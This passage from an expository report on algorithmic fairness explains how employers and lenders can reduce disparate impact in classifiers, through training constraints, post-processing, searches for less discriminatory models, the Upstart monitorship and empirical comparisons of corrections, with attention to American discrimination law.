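A more serious problem is that the employer must know each new applicant's group to look up their percentile. The correction therefore treats people with the same test score differently by race or sex, much as race norming did. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that it resembles practices under legal scrutiny. They add that the employer could instead calculate percentiles within other categories, as Texas did when it admitted the top tenth of every high school class to its state university. This avoids using race directly but makes the correction less precise.

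### Constraining the classifier during training

A developer who controls the training procedure can build the target into it. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, start from a general version of the four-fifths rule that they call the p% rule. It requires the lower of two groups' selection rates to be at least p% of the higher. The four-fifths rule for two groups is the case p = 80.

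Training programs cannot easily handle this rule, because they improve a model through many small adjustments. A selection rate stays the same while a person's score creeps towards the cut-off and then jumps when it crosses. Zafar and colleagues therefore replace the ratio with something smoother, the covariance between group membership and distance from the cut-off:

[(*z*₁ − *z̄*) × *d*(*x*₁) + … + (*z*ₙ − *z̄*) × *d*(*x*ₙ)] / *n*

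Here *z* is 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B, *z̄* is its average, and *d* is how far a person lies above the cut-off (negative if below). The computer looks for the rule with the smallest loss among those whose covariance is between −*c* and *c*. The developer tries smaller values of *c* until the impact ratio on separate test data is high enough. For common models such as logistic regression, the computer can reliably find the best solution for each *c*. The classifier uses group membership only in training.

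With two groups, the covariance is the difference between their average distances from the cut-off, multiplied by A's share and B's share of the applicants. It is therefore zero whenever the averages are equal, even if the selection rates differ. Suppose five members of A lie one point above the cut-off and five lie one point below, while in B one person lies nine points above and nine lie one point below. Both averages are zero, but the selection rates are 50% and 10%. Zafar and colleagues found that lower covariance went with higher ratios of selection rates in their data, but they say they have no formula connecting the two. The method also failed to reach parity for a racial category that made up 0.8% of one data set.

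The paper also gives a second version of the method for the "business necessity" clause. It minimises the covariance while limiting the loss to (1 + γ) times the lowest loss the model can achieve. With γ = 0.05, the employer accepts a loss up to 5% above the minimum. The name is misleading, because a model can have a very low loss on labels that have little to do with the job. The formula is closer to the third step of an American case, the search for a less discriminatory alternative.

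The second version can also protect people who would otherwise lose their places. In an experiment with a bank's marketing data, the ordinary constraint narrowed the gap only by changing decisions for people in the favoured age groups from "yes" to "no", so nobody in the other group gained. In the applicant example, an employer could reach a ratio of 0.80 by rejecting 57 more members of A and inviting nobody new. Zafar and colleagues prevent this by limiting the loss for each person the original classifier accepted. The constrained classifier then has to accept more people overall, and it is less accurate at the same ratio.

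### The reductions method

Agarwal and colleagues avoid the covariance and constrain the selection rates themselves. Their method works with any training program that lets the developer assign a cost to each possible mistake. For demographic parity, the problem is to

minimise err(*Q*) subject to |*s*ᴬ(*Q*) − *s*(*Q*)| ≤ ε and |*s*ᴮ(*Q*) − *s*(*Q*)| ≤ ε

where err is the share of wrong decisions, *s* is the overall selection rate and ε is the permitted gap. *Q* is a mixture of classifiers, which means that the employer draws one at random for each decision. The absolute values stand for four separate limits, two for each group. A standard device called a Lagrangian turns the limits into penalties:

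*L*(*Q*, λ) = err(*Q*) + λ₁*v*₁(*Q*) + λ₂*v*₂(*Q*) + λ₃*v*₃(*Q*) + λ₄*v*₄(*Q*)

Each *v* is the amount by which the classifier exceeds one of the limits, and each λ (unrelated to the λ of a partial repair) is the price of exceeding it. The solution is a *Q* that makes *L* as small as possible and a set of prices that makes it as large as possible, so that neither can improve given the other. The computer approaches it by alternating:

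1. Train a classifier using the current prices.
2. Measure the selection rates, and raise the price of any limit that the classifier exceeds relative to the others.
3. Average the classifiers and the prices so far. Stop if changing either one could improve *L* in its favour only by a tiny amount, and otherwise go back to step 1.

With two groups, the adjustments combine into a penalty for selecting members of group A and a bonus for selecting members of group B. The penalty times A's share of the applicants equals the bonus times B's share. If A makes up 60% of applicants, a penalty of 0.10 for A therefore means a bonus of 0.15 for B. A classifier that would otherwise select anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified then requires 55% from members of A and 42.5% from members of B, provided the features reveal the group. For someone whose features make membership in either group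 equally likely, the average adjustment is a bonus of 0.025, which puts the cut-off at 48.75%. Because the adjustment depends on what the features reveal about group membership, a classifier that never receives applicants' sex can end up favoring people with long hair if women are the group that gets the bonus.

The permitted gap ε is in percentage points, so it does not correspond to a fixed impact ratio. If the employer selects 31.5% of all applicants and ε is 4 points, B's rate can be as low as 27.5% while A's is 34.2%, a ratio of 0.80. If the employer selects only 10%, the same ε allows rates of 6% for B and 12.7% for A, a ratio of 0.47. A developer who wants to apply the four-fifths rule should write it directly as the constraint 0.8 × *s*ᴬ − *s*ᴮ ≤ 0. The method allows this because it accepts any linear inequality in such rates. It can also enforce equalised odds, but not calibration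 or predictive parity, which depend on who is qualified among the people the classifier selects.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier has nearly the lowest error of any mixture of the available classifiers that meets the limits. On new applicants from the same population, each group's rate may miss its limit by a margin that is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size in the training data. The margin for a group with 100 records is therefore about ten times as wide as for a group with 10,000. The guarantee does not cover a different population, such as the applicants who arrive after a recruitment drive.

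The mixture is awkward for an employer because it could accept an application one day and reject the same application the next. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also suggest a grid search, in which the developer trains one classifier for each of a range of surcharges and picks the one with the best combination of accuracy and disparity. Under demographic parity, the developer has one number to vary with two groups and three with four groups. Equalised odds with four groups requires six, which they consider too many to search.

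### Moving the cut-offs

If an employer has scores and knows everyone's group, it can use a separate cut-off for each group without changing the model. American law forbids this for employment tests, but it is a benchmark for other corrections to the same scores because it narrows a gap between groups with the least loss of accuracy.

Suppose the employer keeps its 315 places. To reach a ratio of 0.80 it must select 205 people from A (34.2%) and 110 from B (27.5%), so 20 places move from A to B. The cost in qualified people is

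places moved × (share qualified among those dropped − share qualified among those added)

As an illustration, if 70% of the people dropped from A and 55% of those added from B were qualified, the employer would lose 14 qualified people and gain 11. The number of qualified people selected would fall from 252 to 249, and their share of everyone selected would fall from 80% to 79%.

Meeting the target only slightly reduces the expected number of qualified people selected, because it changes the outcome only for people near the cut-off. The groups' averages hardly matter. If the scores are calibrated and the employer starts with one cut-off for everybody, the first member of A dropped and the first member of B added are almost equally likely to be qualified, so the first exchange makes almost no difference. Each further exchange drops a somewhat stronger member of A and adds a somewhat weaker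 member of B.

The number of qualified people lost therefore rises faster than the number of places moved. Full demographic parity would mean selecting 189 people from A and 126 from B, which moves 36 places. If applicants' scores are spread evenly around the cut-off, the loss grows with the square of the number of places moved, from 3 qualified people at 20 places to 3 × (36/20)² ≈ 10 at 36 places.

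The net loss of qualified people also depends on how many people score near the cut-off. If 20 members of B fall just short, the employer needs to lower B's cut-off only slightly, but if few do, it has to lower it much further. There may be no net loss if the scores understate B's ability. If 75% of the added people were qualified instead of 55%, the employer would gain 15 qualified people and lose 14.

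An employer with room for 30 more interviews can meet the target without dropping any of the qualified people it has already found. If it keeps all 225 people from A and invites 120 from B, the ratio is exactly 0.80.

### Equalising error rates after training

Hardt and colleagues move the cut-offs to meet equal opportunity or equalised odds instead of a selection rate. For every possible cut-off, the developer calculates the shares of each group's qualified and unqualified people that the employer would select. For equal opportunity, the developer picks one cut-off per group so that the employer would select the same share of qualified people from each. Among the pairs that do this, the best has the lowest expected loss from errors.

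Equalised odds is harder because the shares of qualified and unqualified people selected must both match across groups, and there may be no useful pair of cut-offs that achieves this. Hardt and colleagues solve the problem by changing some decisions at random. In the running example, the classifier selects 60% of the qualified people in both groups, but it selects 15% of A's unqualified people and only 6.4% of B's. Suppose the developer has only the classifier's decisions, not the scores, and that both kinds of error are equally bad. The best solution then leaves A's decisions alone and makes B's less accurate. The employer rejects a random 6.4% of the people in B whom the classifier selected, and selects a random 9.6% of those the classifier rejected. About six people in B lose their places and 30 gain one, of whom about 25 are unqualified.

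The method guarantees the best result possible with the existing decisions or scores. If the scores are nearly as good as the best possible ones, the result is nearly as good as the best classifier with equalised odds. For example, suppose that among the qualified and unqualified members of each group, the share above any cut-off differs by at most one percentage point between the existing scores and the best possible ones. If each error adds a loss of at most 1, the average loss is then at most 0.028 above the minimum under equalised odds. Better scores can also reduce or remove the need for randomisation, so an employer should look for them before randomising decisions.

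Hardt and colleagues identify a deeper limit. One lender's score might rely partly on the languages people speak at home, which reveal ethnicity but don't otherwise help predict repayment. Another lender's score might rely on wealth, which affects repayment and differs between ethnic groups. The statistics on scores, groups and repayments can be identical for both lenders, so the method makes the same correction to both. Someone has to look at the features to see that only the first lender is profiling people by ethnicity.

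Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, extend this approach to several criteria at once. They first find the true and false positive rates that each group can reach with the existing scores. From these they choose the most accurate combination that keeps the gaps between groups within set limits. Finally, they reach the chosen rates by replacing a fraction *m* of a group's decisions with coin tosses that select people with probability *q*:

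new rate = (1 − *m*) × old rate + *m* × *q*

The same formula applies to both rates. For group B above, *m* is 16% and *q* is 60%. Ignoring the classifier for 16% of B's applicants and selecting 60% of those at random gives a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 15%, as in the previous method.

Jiang and Dobriban aimed to keep the gaps in selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and precision within 5 percentage points. On the COMPAS data and a census data set, the average gaps met this limit except in precision, where they were 7 points. Accuracy fell from 68% to 61% on COMPAS and from 79% to 69% on the census data. A method given the test answers reached only 62% and 69%, so the criteria account for most of the loss in accuracy. Jiang and Dobriban report changing only 6% and 3% of decisions, but these figures count only the changes made by coin toss and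 leave out those made earlier by moving the cut-offs. The total for the census data must be higher, because accuracy cannot fall by 10 points unless at least 10% of decisions change.

Such corrections also leave unchanged how the original model calculates its scores. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) imagine a discriminatory policing model whose owner lowers the risk scores of some members of the disadvantaged race until the average scores for each race match. The model still treats the other members unfairly. They propose to find the part of the model that causes the disparity. In a linear model, which adds up weighted features, a part can include any fraction of each term. For example, all of the commuting-distance term and 70% of the schooling term may together track race more closely than either term does alone. A part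 counts as a proxy if its squared correlation with the group exceeds one threshold and its share of the variation in the model's output exceeds another.

The developer can exempt a feature that the job clearly requires, and the search then ignores proxies based on it. In one of the two policing data sets, the strongest remaining proxy was much weaker after a feature was exempted, which suggests that this single feature explained much of the disparity. The search finds proxies but does not remove them, and it is most useful before retraining, when a developer has to decide which features to drop and which to justify.

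### When the classifier is a language model

An employer that instead screens résumés with a general-purpose language model trained by another company can't reweight the original training data or constrain the training. Names, clubs and phrasing in the résumés also act as proxies for protected traits. Ionescu and colleagues mention evidence that such models favoured applicants with stereotypically male names.

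Correcting a model after training is possible but harder. Xiao and colleagues note that some of the best corrections are difficult to apply to models that do not output probabilities, and a language model may return only "invite" or a rating from 1 to 10. Suppose it rates 90 members of B at 8 or higher and 60 at 7. An employer that selects the 90 and wants 20 more from B has to choose them from the 60 rated 7, either at random or with a further test. The employer also can't tell what a 7 means for either group until it compares past applicants' ratings with their later performance.

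Instructing the model to keep the impact ratio above 0.80 does not solve the problem. A model that processes one résumé at a time cannot control a ratio that depends on the whole batch, and giving it the whole batch along with each applicant's race means the employer is openly using race to decide about individuals.

A better approach is to use the language model only to extract relevant facts, such as years of experience or certificates, and then train a small classifier on those facts. This makes all the methods above available again and lets the employer see which facts affect the classifier's decisions. The employer should check that the extraction is equally accurate for every group, because a model that misses foreign qualifications would reintroduce the disparity during extraction.

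If the vendor lets the employer fine-tune the model, or train it further on the employer's own examples, the employer can resample those examples as Kamiran and Calders suggest. Resampling may not remove associations that the model learned earlier. The employer can also test several versions of its instructions, none of which mention race or sex, and keep the one with the smallest disparity among those that work equally well. It should measure the selection rates again whenever the vendor updates the model.

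### Choosing a method

The grid-search version of the reductions method is usually the best starting point for an American employer that can retrain its classifier. It targets selection rates directly, produces a single deterministic classifier, and does not need the applicant's group at decision time. An employer that can't retrain has fewer lawful options, and may do better changing vendors than adjusting the scores.

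| Method | Access to the model | Group data needed | Legal exposure in US employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lower cut-off for everybody | Scores | For measurement only | Fairly low |
| Rewording a language model's instructions without mentioning the trait | Instructions only | For measurement only | Fairly low |
| Removing proxies found by Yeom and colleagues' search | A linear model, and the ability to retrain it | For the search only | Fairly low |
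| Reweighing or resampling | Training data, and the ability to retrain | In training | Unsettled |
| Changing labels | Training data, and the ability to retrain | In training | Unsettled, and hard to defend if the labels were accurate |
| Covariance constraint | Full control of training | In training | Unsettled |
| Reductions method | Ability to retrain many times with different costs | In training | Unsettled |
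| Quantile repair by race or sex | Training data, and the ability to retrain | In training and for every applicant | Very high |
| Changing the recorded group | Training data, and the ability to retrain | In training and for every applicant | Very high |
| Separate cut-offs | Scores | For every applicant | Very high |
| Randomised decisions to equalise error rates | Scores or decisions, with labels for past applicants | For every applicant | Very high |

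## Searching for a less discriminatory algorithm

Retraining a classifier on the same records with a different random starting point usually gives a model that is about as accurate as before but decides differently about some people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. In the running example, the original model and the alternative find almost the same number of qualified people, but the original has an impact ratio of 0.60 and the alternative has one of 0.75. Accuracy is therefore a weak reason for an employer to use the original.

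The employer therefore needs some other reason for its choice. This matters most at the third step of an American disparate impact case, which depends on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Multiplicity suggests that such an alternative will often exist.

### The proposed duty to search

In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Emily Black, Pauline Kim and three co-authors argue that companies should have to look for less discriminatory alternatives before they use a model. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025), which Black co-wrote, summarises the reasoning. A company typically defends a disparity by saying that its model is as accurate as possible and that reducing the disparity would make it less accurate. This defence makes little sense if equally accurate models with smaller disparities exist, so the company should first check that none is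 easily available. It is also in a much better position to check than a rejected applicant, because it has the data and trains the model anyway.

Critics object that such a search could go on forever, since the next model might always be slightly less discriminatory than the last. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) quotes this line from a financial services blog: "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". Regulators have also been inconsistent about the search. HUD wrote in 2020 that companies need not accept "materially greater costs" for an alternative, but in 2023 that somewhat higher costs alone do not rule one out. The CFPB called on lenders to search in 2023, but by 2026 it no longer required them to consider disparate impact.

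The objection is sound against a duty to find the least discriminatory model, but not against a duty to make a reasonable effort. Developers already try many versions of a model to improve its accuracy and stop when further gains look small. They could do the same to reduce disparity. However, the duty is only a proposal. Title VII leaves the search to the plaintiff, and the Office of Legal Counsel would accept only an equally effective alternative. A European employer has more reason to search, because it has to prove necessity itself.

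### Running the search

A basic search goes as follows:

1. Choose the performance measure and the tolerance, which is the largest loss of performance that the employer will accept. An employer that does this afterwards can pick whichever measure favours the model it already has.
2. Generate candidate models.
3. Discard the candidates that miss the tolerance. Compare the disparities of the rest on held-out data, which the developer kept out of training.
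4. Measure the winner again on a further set of data that played no part in choosing it.
5. Record every model tried, its results and the reason for the final choice.

The easiest way to generate candidate models is to change the random seed (the number that starts the random choices) or retrain on random resamples of the data. The developer can also vary the features, or hyperparameters such as the depth of a decision tree. With these methods, the developer uses race or sex only to compare finished models. Training under a fairness constraint is aimed more directly at low disparity, but it uses the trait during training.

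Gillis, Meursault and Ustun proposed an exhaustive search among linear classifiers, written as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. They minimise disparity while limiting the false positive and false negative rates. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that the search either finds a model that meets the business constraints or establishes that there is none. This answers the complaint about endless searching, but only for linear models and one fixed data set.

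Samad and colleagues recommend starting with what they call a horizontal search, which compares different families of models before fine-tuning any of them. They trained five kinds of model on American mortgage applications from 2021 and compared how often each wrongly predicted a denial. The gap in this false positive rate between white and black applicants ranged from 4 percentage points for a method that copies the most similar past cases to 43 points for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They then plotted the expected value of each model's loans against the share of black applicants it denied. They call this approach relational because it judges a model against the other available models instead of against a fixed mathematical standard.

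Comparing model families early is sensible and takes little effort, but the mortgage results are weak evidence about which family to choose. Samad and colleagues assumed that every approved loan was repaid and every denied one would have defaulted, so their accuracy figures measure agreement with past lenders' decisions. The model with the lowest denial rate for black applicants also used race as an input, which American lenders may not do.

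An earlier study, *Understanding trade-offs in classifier bias with quality-diversity optimization* (Jaramillo, Squires and Togelius, 2024), applied the four-fifths rule to promotions. Its algorithm repeatedly alters small neural networks and keeps the most accurate one for each square of a map. One axis of the map is women's selection rate divided by men's, and the other is the same ratio for two age groups or two racial groups. In the "fair zone", both ratios lie between 0.8 and 1.25.

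| Sample | Most accurate model | Its ratio, women to men | Most accurate model in the fair zone | Its ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotions, men and women promoted equally often | 65.5% | 1.27 | 64.4% | 0.84 |
| Promotions, 65% of men and 35% of women promoted | 68.8% | 0.24 | 64.8% | 0.83 |
| Census data on high incomes | 84.8% | 0.34 | 83.3% | 0.80 |

In the second sample, women's promotion rate was 0.54 times men's, but the most accurate model's ratio was 0.24, so it exaggerated the disparity in its data. A manager could use such a map of accuracy and disparity to see how much accuracy would be lost with each step towards parity. However, Jaramillo and colleagues measured both on the same people that the algorithm had used to choose the networks, so the results may not hold for other people.

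### Alternatives that only look better

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows how badly a comparison on old data can mislead. Suppose a plaintiff has the employer's training records and a list of the people who applied later. The plaintiff proposes a rule that selects everyone labeled "qualified" in the training records and everyone on the later list. As long as no two applicants are identical, the rule has perfect accuracy on the records and no disparity on the list, but it is useless for evaluating anyone who applies afterward.

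No judge would accept that rule, but Laufer and colleagues see no clear line between it and ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data. A flexible enough neural network can also fit its training data perfectly. Developers detect overfitting by testing a model on data held out from training, but at trial there may be none left, because the plaintiff could have used all the available data to build the alternative. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that people can *reasonably project* to be at least as accurate and to have a significantly smaller disparity. If a plaintiff's complex neural network outperforms an employer's simple model on the old data, a judge should still ask whether it would do so on new applicants.

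Whether an employer is to blame for a disparity can depend on which data are used to compare models. An employer might choose between two models that look identical during development, then find from a year of records that the other would have had a smaller disparity. Laufer and colleagues suggest judging the employer's past conduct by the data it had before deployment, since it could not have known the rest. A court deciding what the employer should do in future would want all the data.

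Even an honest search can favor a model that looks less discriminatory by chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 15 percentage points, and the developer tests each on a different sample of 600 people from A and 400 from B. The smallest measured gap will be only about 8 points. Testing all the models on the same people reduces this effect, because chance affects similar models in similar ways, but does not remove it. The selected model therefore needs a final test on fresh data.

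Laufer and colleagues tested a simple search in this way. They trained 100 variants of a model, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of data, and measured it on another. They compared it with the average variant and repeated the choice 2,000 times. Utility here means the true positive rate minus a multiple of the false positive rate. On the census data, the results were:

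| Model and source of variation | Change in gap (points) | Change in utility (points) | How often the chosen model also had the smallest gap on the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampling | −4.5 | −1.1 | 73% |
| Logistic regression, resampling | −1.7 | −1.9 | 64% |
| Random forest, random seeds | −0.6 | +1.3 | 30% |
| Random forest, resampling | −1.0 | +1.2 | 37% |

All four reductions in the gap were statistically significant, and with random forests the search also improved utility. On a much smaller data set of German borrowers, where the gap was already small, none of the reductions was significant, and the chosen model was the best one less than 2% of the time.

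The last column matters for record-keeping because even a careful employer will often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory, and its records will show this. Some scholars have suggested punishing companies for considering and rejecting such models. Laufer and colleagues advise against this, and they seem right, because it would punish companies that searched and kept records while sparing those that did neither.

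### The limits of a search

When base rates differ, a perfect classifier has unequal selection rates, so a company might argue that lower disparity always costs accuracy. Laufer and colleagues prove that the trade-off becomes unavoidable only above a certain level of utility:

U* = 1 − min(*n*₁/*n*₊, λ*n*₂/*n*₋) × (difference in base rates)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups with the higher and lower base rates, *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people, and λ is the weight on false positives. In the running example, a perfect classifier selects 300 people from A and 120 from B. The employer could equalise the selection rates by rejecting 120 qualified members of A, which lowers the true positive rate by 29 points, or by accepting 80 unqualified members of B, which raises the false positive rate by 14 points. If λ is 1, the second option reduces utility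 less, so the threshold is 0.86. The original model's utility is 0.60 − 0.11 = 0.49, which is below the threshold, so some set of decisions with equal selection rates is at least as useful.

This refutes the claim that no alternative could exist, but, as Laufer and colleagues say, it does not help anyone find one, because the proof allows decisions based on knowing who is really qualified. They also prove that deciding whether a less discriminatory classifier exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. But a company with full information about its applicants could quickly find a classifier arbitrarily close to the least discriminatory one. If the law ignored trivial improvements, a company could not use the difficulty of finding the very best model as an excuse.

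Dai and colleagues get a more encouraging result by treating a model as a list of yes-or-no decisions, one for each person. If *p* is a person's probability of being qualified, the most accurate list selects everyone with *p* above 0.5. Reversing one decision among *N* people lowers expected accuracy by |2*p* − 1|/*N*, so reversing a decision about someone with *p* = 0.51 barely lowers it. To shrink the gap in selection rates, the computer sorts people by this loss in accuracy, then reverses the acceptances in A and the rejections in B with the smallest losses.

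Reversing the decisions in each group that least affected accuracy removed the gap entirely. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point in the German credit data and in a set of health records, and by just over 2 points in the census data. But this method amounts to using a separate cut-off for each group, which American law forbids for employment tests, so the figures are better read as a limit on what lawful methods could achieve with the same predictions.

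Dai and colleagues also estimate how many such lists exist. If people's values of |2*p* − 1| are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the formula implies roughly 10⁷⁹ lists for 1,000 people within one percentage point of the best accuracy, and 10¹¹¹ within two. Most of them could not come from any ordinary training method. With a large data set, nearly all of them lose almost as much accuracy as the tolerance allows, so an employer that accepts a loss of two points and picks a list at random should expect to lose about two points.

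Picking at random is also a poor way to reduce disparity. In the German data, the smallest gap among 40 random lists within two points of the best accuracy would typically be 46% smaller than the most accurate list's gap. In the health data, random lists helped little, though random linear models did better.

The choice between near-equal models also changes the decisions many individuals receive. In the German data, lists within two points of the best reversed 12% of decisions on average. The list that first eliminated the gap reversed 11.6% of decisions about women and 3.3% of those about men, partly because women were the smaller group, so each reversal shifted their average more. A person whose application depends on a random seed might reasonably call any outcome arbitrary, whether or not the employer searches for a less discriminatory model.

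### When to stop

Hays and colleagues treat the search as an optimal stopping problem, in which the company decides after training each model whether another is worth the cost. The company sets a threshold γ, the cost of training one more model divided by the value of reducing the disparity by one unit. It stops when the expected reduction in disparity from another model falls below γ. The expected reduction is the chance that the new model beats the best so far, multiplied by the average reduction when it does.

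The company does not know this chance, but Hays and colleagues derive an upper bound for it after *t* models:

1 − ((*t* − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(*t* − 1))

Here δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails at any point in the search. To bound the size of the gain, the company can cautiously assume that any better model might have no disparity at all. Suppose the best model so far has a gap of 8.75 points, like the alternative in the running example, and δ is 5%. After 100 models, the chance that the next one is better is at most 7.4%, so the expected gain from it is at most 0.65 points. After 1,000 models, the expected gain is at most 0.09 points. The company can stop at any point and show the calculation to a court.

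Hays and colleagues tried this on census, employment and mortgage data, with three kinds of model. They drew samples of 3,000 records and trained 5,000 models on each. The gap between groups often differed by about 20 points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, the true gain from training another was only hundredths of a percentage point. With the stopping rule, they generally trained tens of models more than necessary, and the rule performed worse with logistic regression and on the mortgage data. The extra training hardly matters for small models, since 1,000 of them cost about four cents to train.

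The 20-point spread is much larger than the improvements Laufer and colleagues found, but it is the gap between the extremes among thousands of models trained on little data. Hays and colleagues expect less variation and higher costs with the large data sets that lenders use.

The guarantee covers only repeated use of one training procedure. A company could choose a procedure that produces nearly identical models, stop early, and truthfully certify that training more models the same way would not help. A court should therefore also ask whether the company tried other features and families of models. Setting γ also requires someone to decide how much a reduction in disparity is worth, which the law does not specify. But a regulator can run the method in reverse and use the point at which a company stopped to estimate how little it valued a further reduction.

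### Estimates by outsiders

A plaintiff often has neither the employer's data nor the money to train a large model. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate whether a better model exists without building it. The plaintiff needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the contested model's size and how much data it was trained on. The plaintiff then trains small models, penalizing the gap between groups by a different amount in each, and plots each model's loss against its gap. The lower edge of these points is the frontier, which shows the lowest loss found at each gap.

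Cen and colleagues derive a formula for how this frontier moves as models grow:

lowest loss = *a* + *b*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β + *f*(gap)

*N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of training records. A larger model or more data lowers the whole curve without changing its shape, so one can estimate the shape using small models. The function *f* has three unknown constants, bringing the total to seven, and Cen and colleagues say as few as seven small models may be enough. If the employer's model lies far from the predicted curve, a less discriminatory one with the same loss probably exists.

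The idea is promising, but the evidence is thin. Cen and colleagues tested it on data for 10,000 invented people, and varied the size of the model but not the amount of data. The curves fitted well, but several different sets of constants fitted the same points. With seven constants and only seven models, the plaintiff would also have no spare models to check the fit against. Cen and colleagues describe the method as conservative because the real frontier can only be better than the one found by experiment. That is true of the small models, but a poorly fitted curve could still overstate what a large one can achieve.

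Such an estimate may not win a case, since an employer cannot easily refuse to adopt a model that nobody has built. Cen and colleagues suggest that it may be more useful earlier in the case, to persuade a judge to order the employer to disclose its data or model.

### The Upstart monitorship

The best public record of a search on a real lending model comes from Upstart, an American consumer lending platform. It uses machine learning and unusual data, including borrowers' education, to approve and price loans. In 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that Upstart charged people more if they had attended historically black or Hispanic-serving institutions. Upstart disputed this, but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examine its model as an independent monitor.

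The monitor investigated any approval gap that was statistically significant and had an impact ratio below 0.90, a stricter trigger than the four-fifths rule. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports that only black applicants' ratio was that low. The monitor found no sign that any single input was a close proxy for race, although its method could not detect proxies formed by combinations of inputs. It then searched for alternatives and found one that would probably have been viable. Upstart had already updated its model by then, which made the alternative obsolete, as happens whenever a search takes longer than the interval between updates. The monitor therefore recommended that the company repeat the search on later versions.

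Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but the parties never agreed on how well a less discriminatory alternative must perform. In Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the monitor maintained that an alternative performs well enough if it falls within the existing model's likely range of performance. Upstart answered that this standard would reduce accuracy too much and offered an alternative of its own, whose benefits the monitor did not validate. The monitor conceded that a court might require an alternative to match the existing model's measured performance, but warned that lenders would then rarely, if ever, adopt a less discriminatory model.

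In the running example, the original model selects 252 qualified people and the alternative selects 250, so the alternative fails a test of exact equality. But with 315 selections and a precision of 80%, the original's total could easily vary by chance from about 238 to 266. Comparing the models only where they disagree gives a narrower range. Suppose the alternative replaces 15 of the original's selections, 11 of them qualified, with 15 other people, nine of them qualified. The difference is two people, with a margin of error of about five either way, so the data still cannot show that the original is better.

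Under the monitor's standard, a lender with little test data has a wide range, so a much worse model could pass. If each new model only has to fall within the range of the last, performance could also decline a little with every update. A lender can avoid both problems by fixing a tolerance in advance, measuring it from the original model, and comparing the models on the same applicants.

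## What the corrections achieve and what they cost in accuracy

An employer that has found or trained a less discriminatory model still needs to know how much accuracy it would lose by using it. Since 2018, researchers have compared corrections on thousands of models, mostly with public data on income, credit, health and crime. In these tests, a moderate reduction in disparity often lowers accuracy by about one percentage point or less. Some corrections lower it much more, and some make both groups worse off. Very few researchers have studied a corrected model in use.

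### The early comparisons

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) compared different methods using the same data sets and fairness measures. Many of the measures moved together, so a method that narrowed one gap tended to narrow others too. But the results changed when the same records were split differently into training and test data. A developer who tests a correction on only one split may therefore get a good result by chance.

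Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tested 17 methods on eight prediction tasks. The methods significantly reduced performance in 53% of cases and significantly improved fairness in only 46%. In 25% of cases, both got worse. The most successful method beat the others in 30% of cases. These percentages count how often performance or fairness changed, not by how much, so they are better evidence that the methods are unreliable than that they greatly reduce performance.

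A more encouraging result came from people who build models for public agencies. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes that can help only a limited number of people or places:

- mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas, to 500 people at risk of returning to jail
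- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- support for the 10,000 pupils in San Salvador most likely to drop out
- advice for 1,000 school fundraising appeals likely to fail (a hypothetical programme, built on public data)

The uncorrected models found people in need at unequal rates. In Kansas, the true positive rate was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and in El Salvador the disparity between pupils who were old for their grade and the rest reached 250%. Rodolfa and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each group to equalise the true positive rates while keeping the number of places fixed. The disparities shrank substantially, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme, which in Kansas is five of the 500 people.

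The test was also harder than most because Rodolfa and colleagues chose the cut-offs using data from one period and measured the results on data from a later one. The correction was less consistent for small groups. In Kansas, results for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each cohort, varied much more over time than results for black people.

These results are about equal opportunity, but an employer worried about the four-fifths rule needs more equal selection rates. When base rates differ between groups, equal true positive rates can still leave a low impact ratio, as in the running example.

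### Separate cut-offs as the benchmark

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that earlier comparisons had put the simplest correction, a separate cut-off for each group, at a disadvantage. Researchers had usually made it equalise error rates exactly, while allowing other methods to leave some difference between groups. Those methods had also often started from a more accurate model.

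To put the methods on the same footing, Cruz and Hardt proceeded as follows:

1. Train 1,000 models on each data set, some with a fairness method and some without.
2. "Unprocess" every model, by choosing whatever group cut-offs make it most accurate and ignoring fairness. This measures how good the underlying scores are.
3. Take the single model with the best scores, and find its most accurate cut-offs at each permitted gap in error rates.
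4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on new data.

They trained 11,000 models, mainly on American census surveys with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records. In every case, separate cut-offs on the best model matched or beat all the other methods, within the margin of error. The reductions method, one of the best other methods, took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. Fairness methods still had some value, because a model trained with one produced the best underlying scores in three of the five main census tasks.

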